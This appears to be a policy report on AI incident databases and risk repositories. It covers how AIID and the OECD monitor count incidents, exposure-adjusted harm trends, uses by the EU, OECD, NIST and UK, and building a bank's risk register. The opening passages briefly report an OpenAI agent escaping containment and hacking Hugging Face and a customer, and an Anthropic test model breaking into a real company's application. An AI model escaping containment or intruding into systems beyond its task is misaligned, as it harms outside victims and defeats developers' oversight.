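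AIM has at least three entries for the same break-in. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), dated 25 July, places it on 11 to 13 July. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dated 26 July, wrongly places it on 22 July. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), dated 28 July, adds that the agent also got into a customer's account at another company, Modal Labs. AIM's check for repeats evidently failed to merge these entries, so AIM counts the break-in at least three times.

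Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how language models sifting the company's security data flagged the compromise. According to AIM's summary, OpenAI failed to notice for days. As an outside victim, Hugging Face had both the means to detect the attack and a reason to tell its users about it.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) also covers similar events at other developers, including one in which an Anthropic research model scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets during a security test and broke into a real company's application. That case also had a victim outside the developer. If an AI agent misbehaves only on its developer's own computers, the incident will normally appear in public databases only if the developer or a member of staff discloses it.

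The law may not require companies to disclose such cases either. Sidhu and colleagues explain that California requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, although they must report some kinds of deception by a model even if no one is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues also find no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, though other high-risk industries routinely track theirs. A low public count of incidents inside AI companies is therefore no reason for regulators to be less vigilant.

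### Finding the incidents that matter to a policy

A labour ministry would want only the incidents that affect workers. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, tried to find such incidents on 1 August 2024 but could not do so easily in either database.

Ledford filtered AIM for incidents affecting "workers" in the United States from January 2023 onward and found 600, with 6,744 news reports. However, the "workers" label covered engineers under pressure to build AI as well as people whose jobs AI might replace. AIM marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% in the whole database. The share was 70% in arts and entertainment. Ledford suspects that news coverage gives this sector too much weight, since the Hollywood strikes over AI drew far more reporting than most workplace disputes.

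AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their news reports for seven terms. About 126 incidents matched. Ledford read the matching reports and kept the 57 incidents in which AI had already harmed workers or put them at risk. The next table gives the results for four of the terms.

| Search term | Incidents found | Incidents about labour | Share of the 57 labour incidents |
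|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 6 | 6 | 11% |
| Workplace | 37 | 22 | 39% |
| Hiring | 44 | 21 | 37% |
| Compensation | 33 | 11 | 19% |

Searching for "scheduling" returned no irrelevant incidents but missed almost nine in ten of the relevant ones. "Workplace" performed best but still missed more than half. "Compensation" mostly returned irrelevant incidents, such as those involving payments to consumers. Results also depended on reporters' wording, because the same event can be covered as a story about technology, discrimination or jobs. For example, when Amazon's experimental recruiting tool marked down women, some articles blamed sexist data and others barely treated it as a labour issue.

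The totals of 600 and 57 are not comparable because the AIM search covered 19 months in one country and included threats that had not come true, while the AIID search covered every year and excluded speculation. Neither total is an estimate of how much AI harms workers, and the 57 include only incidents found with the seven search terms.

AIM has since adopted a new method, and AIID's records now include MIT risk codes, one of which covers inequality and worse jobs. This should help a labour ministry, but a biased recruiting tool would probably fall under discrimination, so the ministry would still have to search several categories.

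### What the editors cannot know

Better search tools would not settle facts that the sources leave unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, describes these problems based on their work on the database.

Incidents are hard to date when the harm builds up slowly. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use. The end of the harm is also unclear, since some of the children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as one for every family, which could change the annual total by thousands.

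Repeated failures are also hard to count. Several crashes may involve the same driving software, but investigators often discuss them together, without the technical detail a database editor would need to tell them apart. Paeth and colleagues propose linking such cases as "variants" of a known incident. Sidhu and colleagues still list among the field's open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

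Establishing a cause requires knowing what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. The company that runs the system may know more than the press, but its logs can be incomplete or lost, so Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even under compulsory reporting. Severity is also uncertain because reports often leave out how many people a system affected, and for less tangible harms an editor may be unable to tell whether anyone was harmed. Clearer definitions and worked examples made annotators more consistent, but some disagreement remained.

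Databases can partly address doubtful labels by marking them as doubtful. AIID hosts a taxonomy of technical failures that marks each label as "known" or "potential", so researchers can leave out the potential ones. But careful labelling is slow, and when Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, annotators had applied this taxonomy to 188 of AIID's more than 750 incidents and a separate taxonomy of harms to 214.

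### Using language models to classify incidents

Language models can classify every incident in the AIID. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* does this with software from Arcola AI, using MIT's two taxonomies. It also assigns each incident a risk level under the EU AI Act and rates its severity across 13 kinds of harm.

The tracker's charts show fraud and scams making up a growing share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving unreliable systems has shrunk. About half of reported incidents now involve software that generates images, video or voices. These patterns would interest a government deciding where to look first, but a falling share does not mean fewer failures. For example, if unreliable systems had caused 30% of the 149 incidents in 2023 and 20% of the 362 in 2025, the number of incidents they caused would have grown from about 45 to 72.

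The accuracy of the labels is also uncertain. On its charts page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative says the software agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, and promises an article with the evidence. On its overview page, the initiative says it has not yet completed a systematic validation study. On both pages, it advises users to treat the trends as indicative and check them by other means.

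Matching human agreement may also be a low bar. Mengesha and colleagues built a similar tool and compared it with three or four human raters on each of two topics. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On whether an incident fitted the question, the raters' agreement with each other averaged 0.56 for self-driving injuries and 0.68 for chatbots. The model's agreement with the raters was higher, at 0.69 and 0.81. The test was too small to show that the model is better, but it suggests that two careful people could count the same incidents and reach different totals.

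### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for finding out whether a harm is becoming more common for a given amount of use, which the practitioners they interviewed also wanted to know. It starts with a precise question in four parts, which they call SORT. For self-driving vehicles the parts are:

- Subject: vehicles that can drive themselves, leaving out those with driver assistance only
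- Opportunity: each million miles they drive on US public roads
- Risk event: a crash that causes injury or property damage
- Timeframe: a calendar year

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are too weak, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts cannot agree, or if the top of their range is more than 100 times the bottom, the analyst should give no estimate. An incident database can supply a minimum figure for the harm.

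Dividing the change in harm by the change in exposure gives the change in harm per unit of exposure. The result falls into one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit rising | Escalating: needs urgent attention | Concentrating: needs measures for the people still exposed |
| Harm per unit falling | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: may need nothing more |

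For self-driving vehicles, the harm figures come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, which requires companies to report crashes. The mileage comes from an industry association and from Waymo, the largest US operator.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9 times |
| Miles driven | About 57 million | About 187 million | 3.3 times |
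| Crashes per million miles | About 9.4 | About 5.4 | 0.58 times |

Crashes nearly doubled, but miles driven more than tripled, so crashes per mile fell by about 40% and the trajectory is "mitigating". From the count alone, the vehicles would have seemed to be getting worse.

The 2025 mileage is the least certain number in the table. Waymo publishes only occasional milestones, so the researchers scaled up its miles to the whole industry using two estimates of its share, 49% and 68%. The 68% share alone would give about 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million miles, and the 49% share about 234 million miles and 4.4 crashes per million. The crash rate falls with either estimate. When the researchers ran a simulation with rough allowances for error, 91% of the weight went to "mitigating".

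Showing that self-driving vehicles are safer than human drivers would require comparing the two on similar roads, which the falling rate does not do. Most of the crashes damaged property but injured no one, and some may appear twice because more than one company can report the same crash. The raw count is still useful for some purposes. A city planning its emergency services, for example, needs to know that there were 1,021 crashes, however many miles the vehicles drove.

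This example works because the law requires companies to report crashes, so the count did not have to come from AIID or AIM. Comparing two years cancels out under-reporting only if the share of cases that go unreported stays about the same. A legal duty to report helps keep that share steady, but press interest in AI has been growing. If journalists cover twice as large a share of harms this year as last, a count based on news doubles even if the amount of harm stays the same, and dividing by exposure will not correct the error.

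The chatbot example shows how much the method can depend on company data. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often different models gave an undesired response in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to US users of all chatbots. They estimated that chatbots gave an undesired response in 2.4 million of 4 million relevant conversations in 2024, and in 4 million of 12 million in 2025.

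On these estimates, the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%, so the trajectory is again "mitigating", though with only 59% of the weight. The estimated improvement is based almost entirely on OpenAI's statement that its newer models respond better. The researchers had to assume that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT, including the character apps popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the high-profile suicide cases. The incident records barely affected the result, because a few dozen matches are too few to set a useful minimum for an estimate in the millions.

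### Where the method fails

The method works poorly for deliberate harms because attackers do not announce their attempts and victims seldom report the ones that fail. Without the number of attempts, an analyst has no measure of exposure.

Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms was rising or falling, and classed the trend as unclassifiable. In annual data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall at large firms probably reflects changes in who supplied data to Verizon. AIID had one matching incident in the first year and two in the second, while AIM had three and then four.

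They reached the same conclusion about deepfake investment scams. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but the FBI first gave AI its own section in the 2025 report, where about 4,400 of the complaints mentioned it. Nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it. If attempts grew faster than losses, people may be getting better at spotting these scams. If attempts grew more slowly, the scams may be getting more convincing. A government would respond differently in each case, but it cannot determine which one it faces from AIID's 13 matching incidents in 2024 and 21 in 2025.

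The missing numbers on cyberattacks may already exist, because financial firms must disclose many breaches directly to the authorities. A regulator with access to those reports might be able to classify a trend that outside researchers cannot.

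## Where have governments and international bodies adopted them?

Governments and international bodies have adopted incident databases more readily than risk repositories, usually as one source of evidence among several. The example with the most legal weight is a European code that many of the leading AI developers have signed.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a guide to complying with the EU AI Act for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, which covers "systemic risks" from the most advanced models, mentions incident databases. In an accompanying statement, the lead drafters said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the chapter's obligations.

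Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, while other companies have to prove it another way, with more paperwork and less legal certainty. The Commission lists 28 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A signatory that ignored a commitment in the Code would not necessarily be breaking the law, but it would weaken its simplest proof of compliance.

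Two measures in the safety chapter mention incident databases, but neither names a particular one. Measure 3.1 commits signatories to gathering "model-independent information" about a risk, meaning evidence that does not come from testing the company's own model. It lists eight example methods, including web searches, expert interviews and "reviewing and analysing historical incident data and incident databases". Because these are only examples, signatories can meet the commitment without using an incident database.

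Measure 9.1, on tracking serious incidents, is somewhat firmer. It says that signatories "will" review other sources of information, "such as" police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Reviewing outside sources is therefore a commitment, but "such as" again leaves the choice of sources open, so a company could argue that monitoring the news is enough. The Code also says that its measures should be interpreted in light of their purpose, so a company that skipped incident databases would have a stronger case if it could show that its other sources covered the same events.

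The next table shows what signatories commit to at several later steps and how information from a public database could help with each.

| Step in the Code | What a signatory does | Possible use of a public database |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks (2.1) | Lists systemic risks that could come from its model | Past incidents suggest risks to add |
| Test the model (3.2) | Designs tests using the outside information it has gathered | A real attack becomes a test case |
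| Estimate and judge risks (3.4, 4.1) | Estimates how likely and severe the harm is, then decides whether the risk is acceptable | Known cases set a minimum for past harm |
| Update its report (7.6) | Revises its report to the EU's AI Office if the case for accepting the risks has materially weakened | An incident involving a similar model prompts a review |
| Report serious incidents (9.1 to 9.3) | Tracks incidents involving its model and reports them | A record alerts the company to an incident it had missed |

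A public database is probably most useful for updating the report. Under the Code, serious incidents and near misses involving "a similar model" can be grounds for an update. A company can learn about failures of its own model from logs and customers, but it doesn't have these sources for its competitors' models. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, another developer whose models had comparable hacking skills could have read AIID's record and checked whether its reasons for accepting the risk still held.

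A database entry could also trigger a reporting deadline. Signatories must send the AI Office an initial report within two days of becoming aware that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A company that first learns of its model's involvement from AIID then has to find out much more than AIID is likely to contain, including the root cause and whether any safeguards failed. It must keep the documentation for at least five years.

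Risk repositories do not appear in these measures, although Measure 3.1 lists literature reviews, which could include a repository. Signatories start from types of systemic risk that the Code sets out in an appendix, so they have less need for an outside list.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on it. The report is meant to give governments a shared base of evidence. It is not binding and makes no policy recommendations.

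In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use data from AIM to chart "content generation" events, including deepfake pornography, and conclude that the number of incidents reported each month has increased significantly since 2021. They also warn that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime is limited, which makes it hard to tell how much AI adds to the overall risk.

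This uses the incident count carefully, because the claim is about reports, not crimes. The chart may still exaggerate the rise, because AIM's current method dates from November 2024. Unless the OECD also reclassified older news, some of the increase could come from the change in method.

In a passage on gaps in the evidence, Bengio and colleagues write that most evidence of harm from fake content comes from incident databases such as AIID and AIM, "rather than systematic measurement or population-level studies". They suggest that better evidence is missing partly because people and institutions are often too embarrassed to report being defrauded.

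The same chapter gives an example of a rate that a population study can supply but AIID and AIM cannot. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without their consent. A government can compare that rate between countries or repeat the survey to see whether it has changed.

The links to the MIT AI Risk Repository are looser and do not show that Bengio and colleagues used it. They describe risk taxonomies as a starting point for finding the risks of AI in a particular field, but do not name a repository in that passage. The works they cite there include the 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, from which MIT's Domain Taxonomy was developed. Elsewhere they cite a taxonomy of systemic risks co-written by Peter Slattery, the first author of the MIT repository's paper.

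The first edition, published in January 2025, overlapped more with the repository because it covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition leaves these out to focus on risks from the most advanced systems. Even so, the citations reported by the MIT AI Risk Initiative do not establish that the repository was used to choose which risks to cover.

### The OECD's definitions

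The OECD has borrowed more from existing databases than any other official body described here. It began by looking for a definition of an AI incident that its member countries could share. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, set out the definitions of an incident and a hazard that AIM uses, and added three terms for graver cases:

- Serious hazard: an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.
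- Serious incident: an incident with grave results, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- Disaster: a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

The classification draws on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of "serious incident" with the draft EU AI Act and based their definition of "disaster" on those of the United Nations and the Red Cross.

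AIID influenced this work mainly through people. Kevin Paeth, who co-wrote the paper on AIID's editing problems, did the initial research and drafting for the OECD. Sean McGregor, who runs AIID, gave feedback on the definitions and is also named in the acknowledgements of the OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), a paper on AIID's own definitions, in turn credits the OECD's work as a major influence.

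Despite these exchanges, the OECD and AIID still classify near misses differently, so a government that adopted the OECD's terms but used AIID's data would have to separate out the near misses before counting incidents.

Details of the OECD's definition would also affect how many incidents are counted. Training a model on copyrighted material can be an incident before anyone has used the model. The definition covers deliberate misuse as well as malfunction, and a series of small incidents can add up to a serious one.

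The OECD's definitions do not bind its members. Each country can choose which incidents and hazards to cover and decide what "serious" means. Two countries could therefore use the same words and publish figures that are not comparable.

### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD's next step was to decide what an incident report should contain. It wanted countries to agree on this before setting up their own reporting schemes, since aligning the schemes afterwards would cost more. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started from four existing resources:

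| Source | What it describes | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | AI incidents, using two taxonomies | 70 and 18 |
| OECD classification framework | AI systems | 37 |
| AIM | AI incidents and hazards | 27 |
| OECD product recalls portal | Faulty products recalled in 47 jurisdictions | 16 |

The OECD compiled a list of 88 candidate criteria from four sources and cut it to 29. One of the sources, AIID, has two taxonomies that together contain more criteria than the other three sources combined. The OECD kept ten criteria, such as the country where the incident occurred and the people it affected, because they appeared in at least three of the sources. It included the other 19 to fill gaps, such as who is submitting the report and whether the training data contributed to the incident.

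Anyone can use the resulting form, including victims, companies and regulators. Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory. The next table shows how Jake Moffatt, the passenger in the Air Canada case, might have filled them in.

| Mandatory field | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Title | Airline chatbot gives wrong advice on bereavement fares |
| Description | The chatbot misstated the rules, and I paid too much for my flights |
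| How the AI system is related to the incident | Direct cause |
| Submitter | Affected person, with contact details |
| Supporting material | The tribunal's decision |
| Severity | Incident |
| Type of harm | Economic/property |

The date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation behind it are all optional. This keeps the form short for people who do not know these details, but reports without them would be hard to count by year or match with other reports of the same event. Perset and colleagues note that others who build a reporting system may want to make more fields mandatory.

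The form also has an optional field for how widely the system is used, from a pilot project to deployment across several sectors or countries. This roughly indicates exposure, but an analyst could not use it to calculate a rate of harm.

The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* describes the framework as non-binding. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it and say it should complement national reporting rules, not replace them. The OECD also intends to use it in AIM. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes plans to let people submit incidents directly, which would add cases the press never covered. AIID has taken public submissions for years, and Perset and colleagues say its vetting process offers lessons.

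Governments that quote AIM should not present its content as the OECD's position. A notice on AIM's pages, including the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), says that the information does not represent the official views of the organisation or its members. Committees of government delegates reviewed the definitions and the reporting form, but software produces AIM's entries by summarising the news.

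### The United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that many organisations follow voluntarily. The federal government's AI Action Plan gave it the task of working with industry to include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams, which handle events such as cyberattacks. NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026 and said the results would inform future guidelines.

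Two database operators spoke at the workshop, but that does not amount to adoption of their data. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presents NIST's starting point, which divides AI incidents into two categories: attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data, and cases where the misuse or malfunction of an AI system causes harm.

The working definition of the second category covers incidents in which the "development, use, or malfunction of an AI system" caused harm, which is almost the OECD's wording. The slide does not credit the OECD, but the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, because a NIST official, Elham Tabassi, co-chaired the expert group behind the OECD's definition. The OECD's vocabulary may therefore reach US guidance even if AIM's data does not.

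NIST's scope could be much narrower than AIID's. Raunak and Cihon propose recommendations on misuse and malfunction that focus on harm to national security and public safety. The Air Canada case would probably fall outside them. The other planned line of work would update existing cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) discusses how this might apply to NIST's main incident response guide.

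Raunak and Cihon include MITRE's ATLAS, the catalogue of attack techniques, in their list of existing resources, but not AIID or AIM. This fits the purpose of the guidance, because a team responding to an attack needs to know how the attack works and how to stop it, and ATLAS helps more with that than a collection of news reports.

McGregor (2026) presented the operators' case at the workshop in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, arguing that records of accidents and malfunctions are politically difficult to collect. Companies need these records to improve their products, but the records also bear on their liability for the harm. He added that governments use so much AI that they have a direct interest in collecting records of its failures. He also raised open questions for NIST about common data fields, incident management standards and terminology.

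Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT research group FutureTech, gave the keynote. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, he showed AIID's incidents sorted by MIT's taxonomy and noted that most harm from AI goes unreported. He offered the MIT AI Risk Initiative's help with questions such as which risks deserve priority and which harms are accelerating. He also suggested work for NIST, including working out how to move beyond voluntary disclosures and media reports. The workshop materials do not record NIST accepting any of these offers or suggestions.

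In the talk *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) proposed a mandatory repository under federal oversight as an alternative, modelled partly on aviation reporting. It would collect first-hand reports that officials could investigate, and engineers could report failures anonymously. Turri also proposed linking incident reports to government registers of AI systems, so that investigators could trace a system's history before it failed. Turri, who works at Carnegie Mellon University, states in the slides that the ideas are not government policy.

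### The United Kingdom and India

The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September 2026, is a guide for public sector teams that build, buy or run AI systems. Its main guidance does not name any public AI risk database. The toolkit is a starting point for good practice and does not impose new legal duties.

The guidance sorts risks into nine categories of its own, such as fairness, security, and contestability and redress (people's ability to challenge a decision). Some overlap with MIT's domains, while others reflect a public body's concerns, such as running costs and compliance with equality law. A team relying only on these categories could miss wider risks, such as the concentration of power, though a single department's project would seldom affect those much.

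The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* also advises teams to analyse past incidents to predict future risks, but the data it recommends for estimating likelihood comes mainly from the service itself, such as its error rates and uptime. It acknowledges that AI projects often lack historical data. AIID could show a team how similar systems have failed elsewhere, but the team could not use its incident counts to tell whether the chance of failure is, say, 5% or 20%.

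The UK government is building a separate collection to share knowledge between departments. The Government Digital Service encourages each department to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with the service and a team at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That team is also preparing common risk scenarios and mapping their causes. These logs could include problems that AIID and AIM would miss because they never reach the press.

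India has a telecommunications standard for an AI incident database, and public databases may have influenced its design indirectly, through research. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) covers a closely related subject and reviews existing resources, including AIID, AVID and AIM. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) recommends ways to standardise incident reports and cites AIM and individual records from AIAAIC. The papers alone do not establish that the standard drew on this research, and they are not evidence that an Indian regulator uses the databases' records.

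### Named databases and binding rules

The next table compares the main cases.

| Case | Database named | Binding? | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, studying risks | None, only the type | Voluntary, with legal effect | Gathers outside information, with databases as one option |
| EU Code, tracking serious incidents | None, only the type | Voluntary, with legal effect | Reviews outside sources, with databases as an example |
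| International AI Safety Report 2026 | AIID and AIM | No | Reads their data as evidence |
| OECD reporting framework | AIID and AIM, as sources for the form | No | Reports an incident using up to 29 fields |
| NIST workshop | ATLAS, as an existing resource | No | Nothing yet |
| UK toolkit | None in the main guidance | No | Studies past incidents and logs risks |

The documents that name AIID or AIM are not binding, and the one with legal effect mentions only the type of database. Regulators have a practical reason to avoid names, because a rule that depended on one project could fail if the project closed. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* reports that "Where in the World is AI?", an interactive map of AI incidents, had not been updated since 2021 and that its database was no longer accessible. AIID is still active, but it relies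 on volunteers, and McGregor's slides for NIST included an appeal for donations.

Because the EU Code doesn't name a database, a company that follows it can choose between databases that would give it very different results. AIM, for example, holds far more entries than AIID and counts some events more than once. The European Commission could reduce this problem without endorsing a database by asking companies to say which databases they searched, on what dates and with which terms.

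Official bodies have been more willing to borrow a database's structure than to rely on its records. The OECD used AIID's taxonomies to design its form, but it had already started its own monitor, AIM. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, AIM entered its first phase in 2023, alongside the work on definitions. The EU and the UK are also collecting information through their own channels, and Turri's proposal would have the United States do the same.

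Governments have good reasons to build their own systems. They can require companies to report, ask for technical details and investigate what they receive, while AIID's editors can only use what is already public. But official systems may be closed to outsiders. The EU's serious incident reports go to the authorities, and the British logs are for sharing within government. Unless governments publish these records, researchers and smaller companies will still depend on public databases to look up individual cases.

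## How does an organisation turn a public database into its own risk register?

Companies, like governments, usually have to adapt a public database before they can use it. A risk register is an organisation's list of the risks it faces, with a rating, an owner and a response for each. A company can use the MIT repository to find risks for this list, but it could not act on a register that simply copied all 1,725 entries.

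Many entries in the repository overlap, and none has a likelihood or severity rating. Slattery and colleagues say they could not record how risks affect one another. The repository contains nothing about the company's own systems. A leak of personal data is far more dangerous in a chatbot that can read bank accounts than in one that recommends films, but the entry is the same for both. The MIT team acknowledges that organisations need to adapt their risk assessments to their own circumstances, according to VentureBeat's *MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*.

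### The criticism from Eticas

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, also points out in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) that the repository does not show how to measure any of its risks. The company criticises the repository for listing different kinds of thing side by side, such as "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of diversity in development teams". Discriminatory outcomes are a harm, biased data is one way that harm comes about, and the make-up of the team is a possible root cause.

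Eticas illustrates measurement with published test results for an early version of GPT-4. The testers put email addresses into the model's input and tried to make it reveal them. The model never revealed them when it had no example to follow. After one example of a model giving away such data, it revealed the addresses in 51% of trials, and after three examples in 84%. Eticas converts these rates into severity scores of 1, 4 and 5 and grades the model on the worst score. The average rate, 45%, would not have shown that the model resisted only the weakest attack.

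The reply to this criticism is that MIT built the repository as a reference. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, project lead Peter Slattery said the team created it to give newcomers an overview, help people already working on AI risk see where their efforts overlap, and support its own research. Galdon Clavell and colleagues largely accept this, and describe the problems as drawbacks of being comprehensive.

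MIT promotes its AI Risk Repository for practical use. Slattery and colleagues recommend its 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page says that industry uses its work for internal risk assessments. Companies that do this have to work out for themselves how to measure each risk. They cannot get all the measurements from Eticas, which publishes only 32 of its 70 risk subcategories and keeps most of its tests and severity thresholds private.

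### The steps from list to register

An organisation can build a register from a public database in seven steps:

1. Describe the planned use of AI and the people it could affect.
2. Filter the database by domain, cause and timing.
3. Merge entries that describe the same risk, and drop those that do not apply to the planned use.
4. Rewrite each remaining risk as a cause, an event and a consequence.
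5. Rate its likelihood and severity.
6. Give it an owner and choose controls.
7. Set a date to review it.

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot that can answer customers' questions about accounts and fees and freeze lost cards. The bank, its chatbot and all the figures about them are invented.

### Describing the use

Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) propose a way to work out which risks apply to a given use of a foundation model, a model that can do many different tasks. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* starts by dividing the system into six parts, because each part can bring its own risks.

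| Part | Meaning | The bank's chatbot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | The broad field | Customer service in banking |
| Use | The specific problem to solve | Answering questions about accounts and fees; freezing lost cards |
| Context | Who uses the system, and where | Customers logged in to the bank's app, in English or Spanish |
| Data | What the model learned from | The supplier's undisclosed data, plus 50,000 of the bank's past chats |
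| Model | The foundation model | A language model from an outside supplier |
| Prompt | What goes into the model | The bank's instructions, the customer's message and the customer's account records |

Dividing the system this way saves work later. If the bank uses the same model to summarise internal reports, it can reuse what it has learned about the model and reassess only the parts that differ.

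The description should also cover people who never use the chatbot. The bank's list includes joint account holders, people whose names appear in customers' transactions, and call-centre staff who take over when the chatbot fails.

### Filtering the list

The bank can filter MIT's spreadsheet by domain, cause or both. MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks* gives the example of toxic content, where a user can separate systems deliberately trained on it from systems that display it by accident.

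Two combinations of causes seem well suited to a chatbot. The chatbot's own mistakes would come under "AI", "unintentional" and "post-deployment", a combination that Slattery and colleagues assigned to 14% (about 200) of the risks they could code. Abuse by fraudsters would come under "human", "intentional" and "post-deployment", which covers 18% (about 270).

Keeping only those two groups would exclude risks that matter to the bank. For example, a customer who innocently relies on the chatbot for something it cannot do would probably come under "human" and "unintentional". Filtering can also remove relevant risks labelled "other". One source lists "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift" without specifying when the problem arises, so its timing is "other". A filter for "post-deployment" would remove it, although a public chatbot is bound to face such attacks. Another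 245 entries have no causal codes, so any causal filter will exclude them.

It is therefore safer to use the filters to remove risks that clearly do not apply. The bank keeps 12 of the 24 subdomains and drops the rest, such as weapons and environmental harm. Each risk has only one subdomain even if it fits several, so the bank also searches the other 12 for words such as "chatbot" and "customer".

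Next, the organisation removes risks that arise only before deployment, because it can't control how the supplier trained the model. It turns some of these risks into questions for the supplier, such as "How did you screen your training data?"

| Stage | Entries left (invented after the first row) |
|---|---|
| Full repository | 1,725 |
| Keep 12 subdomains, plus search results from the rest | 820 |
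| Remove risks that arise only before deployment | 710 |
| Read the rest and remove those that this type of chatbot could not cause | 150 |
| Merge duplicates | 22 |
| Check each risk against the planned use | 8 |
| Add risks from other sources | 10 |

The filters remove more than half of the entries, but staff still have to read the remaining 710. At a minute each, that takes about 12 hours, which is manageable for a bank but a lot for a small firm.

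### Merging duplicates

The same risk can have different names. IBM's researchers call false output "hallucination", while NIST calls it "confabulation". Galdon Clavell and colleagues have a useful rule. They merge two risks if an auditor would always test them together, and split a risk if it needs two different tests. The bank merges "hallucination" and "confabulation" because it can check for both by comparing the chatbot's answers with its official price list.

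They do not apply the rule strictly. They treat leaks of personal data as one risk, although they test separately for data someone typed into a chat and data the model memorised in training. For a register, it also makes sense to consider who would manage the risk. The bank keeps both kinds of leak in one entry because its security team would deal with either.

The bank could use a language model to suggest which similar entries to merge, with its staff approving each group. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) reports that when MIT researchers tried using language models to extract safety measures from documents, the models sometimes invented measures, combined separate ones or left some out. The models were more useful for suggesting categories that a person then checked.

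### Deciding which risks apply

The 22 remaining risks could affect some customer-service chatbots but not necessarily this one. Piorkowski and colleagues address this problem with questionnaires. They took five risks from IBM's catalogue, the AI Risk Atlas: false output, toxic output, prompt injection (manipulating a model through the text it receives), breach of the model's terms of use, and personal information in data.

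A panel of five AI risk researchers, including one of the paper's authors, then described when each risk might apply. They came up with 14 conditions, between one and five for each risk. One was that a malicious user who can prompt the model may be able to make it produce unexpected output.

The IBM team turned the conditions into questions and assigned each question to the stage at which someone could answer it. The team ended up with three questionnaires because the people who define a project often know little about the model, and the people who choose the model may not know how the organisation will use it. The next table shows shortened versions of some of the questions.

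| Stage and person | Question | The bank's answer (invented) | Possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the use: product owner | Could malicious outsiders send messages to the model and see its replies? | Yes | Prompt injection |
| Choosing the model: data scientist | Did anyone screen the training data for hateful or abusive content? | The supplier's documents do not say | Toxic output |
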